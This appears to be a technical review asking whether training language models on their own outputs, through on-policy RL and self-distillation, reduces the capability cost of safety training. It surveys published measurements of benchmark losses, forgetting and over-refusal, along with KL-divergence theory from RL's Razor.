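# Does training on a model's own outputs reduce the capability cost of alignment?

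## What the capability cost of alignment is and what counts as a model's own output

The alignment tax is the drop in a language model's other abilities that comes with training it to be safe, honest or obedient. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with a burglary may also make it worse at solving mathematics problems or writing code. Many researchers hold that this drop is smaller when the model learns from text it produced itself than when it copies text by people or stronger models. Several different procedures involve training on a model's own text, so stating the claim precisely requires specifying which one is meant.

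### How developers train a language model

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until these probabilities fit an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

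Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next stage. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to assign those answers high probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. This loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For the SFT stage, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors.

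In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers (rollouts) instead of copying supplied ones. Each answer is scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. GRPO, a common RL method, samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In both SFT and RL, a step is one update from a small batch of prompts, and an epoch is one pass through the whole set.

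### The tax as a formula

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. With $M$ benchmarks this comes to

$$\text{tax} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\text{score before}_j - \text{score after}_j\right).$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that safety training takes a model from 80 to 74 on mathematics, from 60 to 59 on coding and from 70 to 71 on following instructions. The losses are 6, 1 and −1, so the tax, which is their average, is 2 points. A negative tax would mean that the model improved on average. Nearly all of the damage here is in mathematics, which the average doesn't show. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a real case in which the same training did no detectable harm on one task and catastrophic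 harm on another.

The formula of Sun and colleagues starts from a pretrained model, but their experiments start from models that can already follow instructions, so "before" in those experiments means before the round of training under study. When the training is for safety, the capability loss is usually called the "safety tax".

Forgetting is the broader term for a drop in earlier abilities after any round of training. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain, which is the increase in accuracy on the trained task, and the drop, which is the average decrease in accuracy on other tasks. The drop is calculated the same way as the tax. Much of the evidence on self-generated text concerns forgetting after a model learns tasks such as arithmetic puzzles or tool use, and it bears on alignment only to the extent that safety training works in the same way.

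Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The usual mathematics and coding benchmarks don't measure this cost, called over-refusal, so measuring it requires a separate set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

The size of the tax matters because it can affect which training developers choose. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raises the general worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a tax gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable, and that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same argument, but also counts how complicated a technique is to implement as part of the tax. This matters here because sampling fresh text throughout training is more work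 than reusing a file.

The source of the training text is only one suspected cause of the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues focus on another, the overlap between safety updates and the directions in parameter space that support general skills. They also list poorly chosen data, badly specified objectives, refusal thresholds, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity.

### A ladder of data sources

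Reinforcement learning (RL) researchers call the model that produces the outputs a policy. On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model, and all other data is off-policy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies this definition strictly, so answers from an earlier version of the same model count as off-policy even though they were on-policy when the model produced them. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, more loosely describes off-policy training as imitation of an external source, which leaves it unclear whether a model's own stored answers count as off-policy. The strict definition is more useful here because those stored answers are the disputed case.

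The table orders the sources of training text from those most foreign to the model to the model's own current outputs. Each row shows a possible training example for the same prompt, "How do I get through my neighbour's front door without a key?"

| Source of the text | The training example |
|---|---|
| Human text | A contractor's answer: "I can't help you get into someone else's home. If you think your neighbour is in danger, call the emergency services." |
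| A stronger model's text | A larger model's refusal in that model's manner, perhaps after a page of reasoning: "Let me weigh who might be asking this and why…" |
| Fixed self-generated text | A refusal that the model itself wrote, once, before training began. Every epoch reuses it word for word. |
| Text renewed each epoch | A refusal by the same model, but the model writes a new one at the start of each pass, and training drops the old one. |
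| Text sampled at every step | Whatever the current model answers, for instance "Sure, here are some ways in…", together with a low score. At a later step the model may refuse, and that answer gets a high score. |

Published experiments have used versions of all of these. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those they trained. Their "Self-SFT" used correct answers that the model had given before training, "Iterative-SFT" generated new answers at the start of each epoch, and GRPO sampled them at every step.

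A model that needs safety training will not refuse every harmful prompt unaided, so its ordinary answers cannot all be used as safety data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a method called ThinkSafe applies the usual workaround. The model receives the harmful prompt together with an instruction to refuse, and a classifier, Llama-Guard, discards any answer that is still unsafe. SFT then uses the remaining answers as responses to the prompt without the instruction. The model wrote these answers itself, but because it was instructed to refuse, they are not a sample of its ordinary behaviour, even at the start of training.

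Stored samples also become outdated as the model changes. If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the update should be zero on average. But each batch is finite, and its mix of answers differs slightly from the model's actual probabilities, so the update changes the parameters. The stored answers then come from an earlier version of the model. Thinking Machines offers this as a possible explanation of how training on a model's own samples becomes off-policy over time. A smaller mismatch occurs in large RL runs, where sampling and updating happen in parallel and the rollouts come from a model that is some updates old. Song and Zheng call this delay policy lag.

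In every row of the table except the last, the example is a good answer for the model to copy. In the last row, where the model samples at every step, the example may well be a bad answer with a score attached, and learning from it requires a different loss. An experiment that compares SFT on stored text with RL therefore changes both the freshness of the data and the loss.

### KL divergence and its two orders

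Several of the methods, and much of the theory, rest on a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In one example, a teacher model refuses the burglary prompt 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, while a student does each half the time. With the teacher first, the divergence is $0.99\ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01\ln(0.01/0.5) \approx 0.64$ nats. With the student first, it is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$ nats. The second number is larger because the student often does something the teacher almost never does, and the student-first order weights each outcome by how often the student produces it. If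 the two models swapped behaviours, the numbers would swap too, because the teacher-first order grows large when the student rarely does something the teacher does often.

KL divergence is called forward when the teacher (or target) comes first and reverse when the student comes first. As Chen and colleagues review, SFT minimises forward KL from the ideal policy to the model, because its loss equals that divergence plus a term that training cannot change. RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimises reverse KL from the model to an ideal policy. That ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

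KL divergence also measures drift, the distance between the starting model and the trained one. Its value depends on the prompts and on the order of the two models in the formula, so a drift figure means little unless both are stated.

### On-policy distillation

In distillation a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The older form runs on text that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation runs on the student's text, and Thinking Machines implements it in four steps:

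1. Load a teacher, usually a stronger model, whose parameters will not change.
2. Sample rollouts from the student, as in RL.
3. Have the teacher compute the probability it would have given to each token of those rollouts.
4. Reward each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and update the student. Then sample again.

The reward in the last step is, on average, the negative of the reverse KL, so training moves the student towards the teacher in the situations the student gets into. Thinking Machines describes RL as on-policy with a sparse signal, SFT on a teacher's text as off-policy with a dense signal, and on-policy distillation as on-policy with a dense signal. It compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result, SFT to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a coach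 grade every move of the beginner's own game.

On-policy self-distillation doesn't need a stronger model. The teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt, called the privileged context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SDFT, in which this text is an expert's answer to the same question, followed by a request for the model to give its own answer. As before, the student answers the question without the extra text, the teacher scores the student's tokens with the expert's answer in its prompt, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The context is removed after training, so whatever it contributed has to be in the parameters.

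The extra text is the only thing that makes the teacher better than the student, so the method depends on the model being able to use it. On a tool-use benchmark, Shenfeld and colleagues' starting model got 42% of the tasks right unaided and all of them with the demonstration in its prompt. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT (the starting model is the second argument in both). This closeness is part of the method's appeal, because it gives the student a better target near where it starts.

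For safety, the context is an instruction and not a solution. Fu and colleagues freeze the teacher and use two contexts. On harmful prompts the teacher's context steers it towards refusal, and on harmless prompts a different context steers it towards helping, which is meant to hold down over-refusal. For a prompt $x$ with context $c$ and a student rollout $y$, they write the loss as

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\parallel\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

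Suppose the student begins its answer to the burglary prompt with "Sure". The teacher, with the refusal context, gives "Sure" a low probability and "I" (as in "I can't") a high one, so the divergence and the correction at that token are both large. Where the student and teacher already agree, almost nothing changes. *EOPSA* (2026) identifies two weaknesses. Once the student is deep into an unsafe answer, the teacher has to continue from that answer, and its guidance collapses. The teacher's instruction also changes its style, so the student learns corrections unrelated to safety.

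In all of these methods, the rollouts come from the current student. The order of the KL divergence does not reliably distinguish the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice, and Fu and colleagues write the forward order but train on an equal mixture of both.

### The question

The claim to test is that, for the same gain in alignment, a model loses less of its other abilities as its training data moves from human-written text towards text sampled from the model itself at every training step.

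Capability costs need to be compared at equal alignment gain, because a model that isn't trained loses no capability and one that is trained lightly loses little. Suppose one method cuts harmful answers from 60% to 10% and lowers the mathematics score by 4 points, while another cuts them to 40% and lowers the score by 1 point. These results alone don't show which method loses less capability for the same gain. The gain also has to include behaviour on harmless prompts, or a model that refuses everything would count as a success.

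The answer may depend on which kind of own output is used. Replacing a stronger model's answers with stored answers from the model being trained changes which model generated the text, while replacing those stored answers with fresh ones changes only when it was generated. One of these changes could help a good deal and the other hardly at all.

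## Measurements of what alignment training costs

Published estimates of the alignment tax range from zero to more than 30 percentage points. The studies differ in what they trained the model to do, how hard they trained it and which abilities they tested afterwards, so their range is a poor guide to the typical loss. The estimates do show that the loss can be large and that some kinds of alignment training nearly avoid it.

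### Early results, 2021 and 2022

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* found little loss of capability in large models, but the intervention was very light. Before each test problem, the researchers placed a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse and models with 13 and 52 billion parameters somewhat better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changes to the test's formatting moved them much more.

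A prompt changes no parameters, so the coding result shows that the prompt confused small models but is not evidence about the effects of training. The researchers also trained the prompt into the model, which they called context distillation. For a prompt $C$ and text $X$ from a large corpus, they minimised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0(X \mid C) \parallel p_\theta(X))$, where $p_0$ is the starting model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. Context distillation is an early relative of on-policy self-distillation, but the student learns on corpus text rather than its own rollouts. It also slightly reduced performance on LAMBADA. The researchers cautioned that heavier alignment training might reduce capability more.

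OpenAI's InstructGPT went through heavier alignment training. After SFT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL with a reward model as the scorer, using the PPO algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues report the 175-billion-parameter model's scores on SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) and French-to-English translation. "Few-shot" prompts included some solved examples, and "zero-shot" prompts included none.

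| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column is the repair. OpenAI kept training on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF, so that the model maximised

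$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right].$$

As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, while $\gamma$ is the weight of the pretraining text. With few-shot prompts, adding the pretraining text removed the whole loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on the other two tests. With zero-shot prompts, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP, so how well it works depends a good deal on how the model is prompted.

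A stronger penalty did not work as well. With $\beta$ at 100 times its default, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and its reward fell sharply. Keeping the model close to its starting point on the training prompts apparently could not replace training on the text that supported the lost abilities. That text was off-policy data, mostly people's writing from the internet, so training on text the model did not write can also protect its abilities.

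The repair doubled the training time in OpenAI's set-up. Raters liked the repaired models about as much as the unrepaired ones. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions on which GPT-3 had scored 25%, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 69% with the repair and 75% without it, using the basic prompt. Part of the reduction in the alignment tax may therefore come from a slightly smaller alignment gain.

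Increasing model size did not reduce the capability loss. On few-shot SQuADv2, RLHF without pretraining text lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 10.8 points, the 6-billion model's by 10.0 and the 175-billion model's by 17.8. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and on translation. Anthropic's finding that a confusing prompt harms larger models less evidently does not extend to RLHF in general.

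Another early fix was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging gave the best trade-off between alignment and retained abilities of the techniques tried in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin and colleagues, 2024). The merged parameters are $\alpha\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{after}}$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the parameters from before RLHF.

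Harmon and colleagues also tested merging and found it unreliable. They merged each of three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoint it had been trained from. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got worse with even a small share of the old parameters. OpenThinker3-7B got much worse, and the merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. The three models had been trained for coding or reasoning, not with RLHF, so the result doesn't refute Lin and colleagues' finding. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had moved further from their starting points than is usual in work on merging.

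### Safety training of reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of safety training on models that had already been trained to reason, which means writing out a long chain of thought before answering. The main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from Qwen-32B-Instruct. The safety training was five epochs of SFT on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets.

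The researchers built DirectRefusal themselves, and each of its examples consists of a harmful question, a short fixed passage of thinking and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought, which its makers had collected from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers tested capability on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). To test safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and measured the percentage of answers that a moderation model classified as harmful.

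| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than it was before it learned to reason. The drop may have occurred because five passes over the same short thought taught the model to think briefly about everything. Training on SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

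SafeChain appears to lose less accuracy than DirectRefusal for each point of harm removed, roughly a quarter of a point against half a point. But accuracy might fall fastest as the last few harmful answers are removed, in which case less training on DirectRefusal could have matched SafeChain. Huang and colleagues tested each dataset at only one amount of training, so their figures cannot show whether this is true.

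Two further models, for which the researchers report GPQA scores, show how much the outcome depends on the starting point:

- On LIMO-32B, SafeChain cost 8.1 points and bought no safety at all, since harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal cost 14.6 points and cut harmful answers to 1.2%.
- On a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain cost only 1.0 point. DirectRefusal cost 15.2.

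Huang and colleagues conjecture that the 1.0-point loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a closely related DeepSeek model and so resembled what this model would have written. The result fits the idea behind training on a model's own outputs, but it is weak evidence. Harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the loss may have been small because the training changed this model less. A loss of 1.0 point on GPQA is also only about two questions, assuming the usual 198-question version.

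SafeChain had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found no such improvement on any of the three tests they gave s1.1-32B. The same safety data can therefore improve reasoning in one set-up and harm it in another.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a wider range of safety methods, and most of the capability losses they report are smaller. They started from three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and averaged scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They define the safety tax as zero whenever the average improves, so the figures here are instead simple differences between their reported averages. Across the six existing methods in their main comparison, results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.5. The 7-billion-parameter model lost between 1.6 and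 5.6 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model between 0.2 and 9.0. Their own method, which adjusts each safety update so that it does not oppose the reasoning update, lowered the average by 0.7 points at 7 billion parameters and raised it slightly at the other two sizes.

Larger capability losses did not reliably come with larger safety gains. At 7 billion parameters, Alpha-Align reduced capability the most, by 5.6 points, and raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 67.8. PPO reduced capability by 3.4 points and raised the safety score to 83.5.

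The same work includes an unusually large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. After safety training with the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The loss is small, but a single knowledge test would not show damage to coding or mathematics, and Huang and colleagues found their largest losses in mathematics.

None of these recent studies compares a leading proprietary model before and after alignment training. They start from openly released models or train small ones from scratch, so the size of the alignment tax in the systems most people use is still an extrapolation.

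### What an average conceals

SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.7 points, but this average is misleading. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 6.0 points, from 39.8 to 33.7. Small gains on three other tests offset a little under half of this drop, and averaging the rest over five tests gives 0.7 points. Programmers might have noticed a large decline that people using the model for general knowledge would not have seen.

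*Alignment Pretraining* provides a second example, from a different stage of training. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents, written by other language models, about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. When included, these documents made up about 1% of the pretraining text. The models then received identical SFT and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

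The researchers compared sibling models rather than one model's scores before and after. They tried adding the documents throughout pretraining, only in roughly the last tenth of it, or in a short extra stage at the end. Scores changed noticeably on four of the seven capability tests they report. ARC Easy covers school science, GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems, and PIQA covers physical common sense.

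| Documents added | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Last tenth | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Short extra stage | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

The researchers call the tax minimal, and an average drop of 2 to 4 points is modest next to a 25-point fall in misaligned choices. But adding the documents throughout training lowered scores on both ARC Easy and PIQA by 11 points. Adding them late avoided the drop on ARC Easy but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points, although the paper describes MMLU as largely unchanged. Each condition had only one training run, which took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers say they could not afford the repeat runs that would show how much.

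Harmon and colleagues apply this concern to individual questions. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its accuracy stays the same, but a person who asks about the forgotten president is worse off. They therefore count both the questions that went from right to wrong during training (forgetting) and those that went from wrong to right (backward transfer). The ordinary tax is the first count minus the second, so it can be zero even when the model has forgotten a great deal.

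They also correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests. In a made-up example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 100 answers went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. A model that guesses when it doesn't know gets one lucky answer for every three wrong ones, so a model with 300 wrong answers should also have 100 lucky ones. Because the model is wrong on 30% of questions after training, 30 of those lucky answers should turn wrong by chance. The method subtracts these 30 from the 100 answers that went from right to wrong and counts the remaining 70, or 7% of the test, as real forgetting. The ordinary tax is zero, since the total score didn't change.

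This correction may be too small. If a model still doesn't know the 100 answers it guessed and guesses again, it would get 75 of them wrong, not 30. However, INTELLECT-2, which its extra training seems to have barely changed, went from right to wrong on 1.3% of questions and from wrong to right on 1.4%. This suggests that chance flips are fairly rare, at least in strong models.

Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 combinations of model and training. None isolates safety training, and the closest is instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% of questions (forgetting) and gained 11.4% (backward transfer). Comparing its average scores before and after would show only an improvement of about half a point. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 8.2% and 11.0%. The losses varied by subject. Llama lost 25.3% of culture questions,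 which cover sports and films, and gained 3.9%, while in mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%.

A model can start getting a question wrong after training without losing the relevant knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some models trained on code wrapped their answers in a program, and that others gave a number where the test required a letter. Coding models appeared to forget a lot when the test used a chat format and much less when the prompt included solved examples. The gap between InstructGPT's zero-shot and few-shot results might have a similar explanation. If so, part of what these studies measure as an alignment tax is a change in how models answer, which a better prompt could reverse.

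Over-refusal can be the largest side effect of alignment training, and capability averages leave it out. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, the original distilled DeepSeek-R1 refused 4.7% of harmless prompts. It refused 35% after safety training with a method called STAR-1, and 65% after training with another, RealSafe-R1. Yet STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the five capability tests by only 4.0 points. After SafeChain training, the model refused only 2% of harmless prompts, but its safety score was far below those from the other two methods.

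### Why these figures do not identify a cause

Some of the smaller differences may be noise, which could easily explain a half-point difference between two training methods but not a 31-point fall. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 10 points that s1.1-32B lost on it after SafeChain training amount to three questions. In the five-test average of Sun, Liu and colleagues, a single AIME question changes the result by 0.7 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 with high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models score too close together for the test to separate them well.

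The greater difficulty is that DirectRefusal and SafeChain differ in several ways at once, including who wrote the text, how varied it is, how firmly it refuses and how long its reasoning is. Huang and colleagues kept the loss, the learning rate and the number of epochs the same, which rules out some explanations, but their comparison cannot show which property of the text caused the damage.

InstructGPT's scores on three benchmarks fell more with on-policy training than with SFT, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. SFT on contractors' answers lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's scores by 3.9 points on few-shot SQuADv2 and 4.9 on translation, and slightly raised its DROP score. RLHF, which learns from the model's own rollouts, lowered its scores on the same three tests by 17.8, 13.4 and 7.5 points. RLHF also followed an earlier round of SFT, used a different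 loss, learning rate and amount of training, and produced answers that raters preferred. The SFT model in the comparison had trained for 16 epochs, while the one from which RLHF began had trained for two.

The amount of training itself affects capability. When OpenAI doubled the length of RLHF for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretraining text mixed in, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. Stopping early would have shown no loss on these tests. Which of two methods appears to preserve more capability can therefore depend on when each run ends.

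Later work shows no consistent advantage for RL either. Among the methods that Sun, Liu and colleagues tested on the 14-billion-parameter model, the capability losses from two RL methods were near opposite ends of the range. TARS reduced capability by 0.8 points and Alpha-Align by 9.0, while STAR-1, which uses SFT, reduced it by 4.7. TARS and STAR-1 reached fairly similar safety scores (84.4 and 87.2), so comparing them favours RL, but they also used different training data.

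Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference between SFT and RL in reasoning training that they grouped the two together. Their data contain two informative pairs, each with a shared starting model:

| Starting size | Model and main training method | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | QwQ, RL | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| 32 billion | R1-Distill-Qwen, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 6.0% | 10.0% |
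| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, RL with GRPO | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | R1-Distill-Qwen, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 8.7% | 14.3% |

At 32 billion parameters, the two methods caused almost the same amount of forgetting, but at 7 billion the RL model forgot more than twice as much as the model trained to imitate a stronger one. That RL model often ignored the instructions in the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, and its answers had a much lower length limit. Different companies trained the models in each pair, with different data and in different amounts, so neither pair is a fair test of on-policy data. Still, the results make it unlikely that sampling from the current model is enough on its own to keep forgetting low.

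## Theory of why a model's own samples should change it less

A prompt usually has many acceptable answers, and a model already prefers some of them to others. Training it to copy another writer's answers can overturn those preferences, but rewarding its own acceptable answers should mostly preserve them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) formalizes this idea in a theorem about KL divergence. The theorem applies to something much simpler than a language model, and it does not prove that other abilities survive.

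### The nearest correct distribution

Suppose a prompt has a finite list of possible answers. The base model gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and an automatic check gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. Let $S$ be the set of right answers and $p(S)$ the base model's total probability of giving one of them. Training should produce a new distribution $q$ that puts all of its probability on $S$. Many distributions do this, and the problem is to find the one with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p)$.

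For a right answer, $p(y) = p(S)\,p(y \mid S)$, where $p(y \mid S)$ is the share of $y$ among the base model's right answers. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_{y \in S} q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,p(y \mid S)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \parallel p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

The term $-\ln p(S)$ is the same for every candidate $q$, and the other term is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. The nearest all-correct distribution is therefore what you get by sampling the base model and discarding the wrong answers (Lemma 5.1 of *RL's Razor*).

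Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer half the time and three right answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The table compares some training targets that give only right answers.

| Distribution | Wrong | A | B | C | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$(new ∥ base), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Base model's right answers | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
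| Equal shares of A, B and C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Filtering doubles the probability of every right answer, so the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A dataset from an outside writer who always gives answer C is just as correct, but its divergence is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats because it makes C 20 times as likely as before. Even a dataset that always gives A, the base model's most likely answer, has a higher divergence than filtering, because it removes the variety in the base model's answers.

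The lemma supports training on fixed self-generated data as much as it supports RL, because sampling once from the base model, filtering, and running SFT on the stored answers also targets the nearest distribution. But Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way forgot much more than models trained with RL. One possible reason is that the stored data has only a few answers per prompt, and repeated passes can teach the model to reproduce them. If the data has a single right answer to the example prompt and the model memorises it, the model's KL divergence from the base model is 1.20, 1.90 or 3.00 nats depending on the answer, or 1.59 on average. RL draws new answers at every step, so no single draw has this much influence.

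### From filtering to policy gradient

In the basic policy-gradient method of RL, the update raises each sampled answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers contribute nothing, and the update is one step of SFT on right answers that the current model has just given. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal describe an idealised version of this process as two alternating steps:

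1. Filter the current policy $\pi_t$, which gives $q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel \pi_t)$. Here $P^*$ is the set of distributions that are always right.
2. Fit the model to the filtered answers, which gives $\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel \pi)$. Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model can represent.

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy. Theorem 5.2 is that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training approaches

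$$\pi_{\text{end}} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi \cap P^*} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0).$$

Training finds the policy closest to the starting policy among those that the model can represent and that always answer correctly, even without an explicit penalty for moving away.

One of the demanding conditions is that the fitting step must be exact, or its errors must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Ordinary training takes one small step and then samples again, which can produce a different final model. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Policy gradient raises the score of each right answer at a rate proportional to its current probability, so A gains on B and B gains on C. By the time 95% of all answers are right, A, B and C make up 79%, 17% and 4% of the right ones, instead of 60%, 30%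 and 10%. If training continued indefinitely, A's share would approach 100%.

Policy gradient departs only slightly from the theorem in this example, at least up to that point. The trained model's divergence from the base model is 0.58 nats, compared with 0.49 for the nearest distribution that is right 95% of the time and 2.68 for one whose right answers are always C. Policy gradient therefore reaches a nearby solution here, but not the nearest one.

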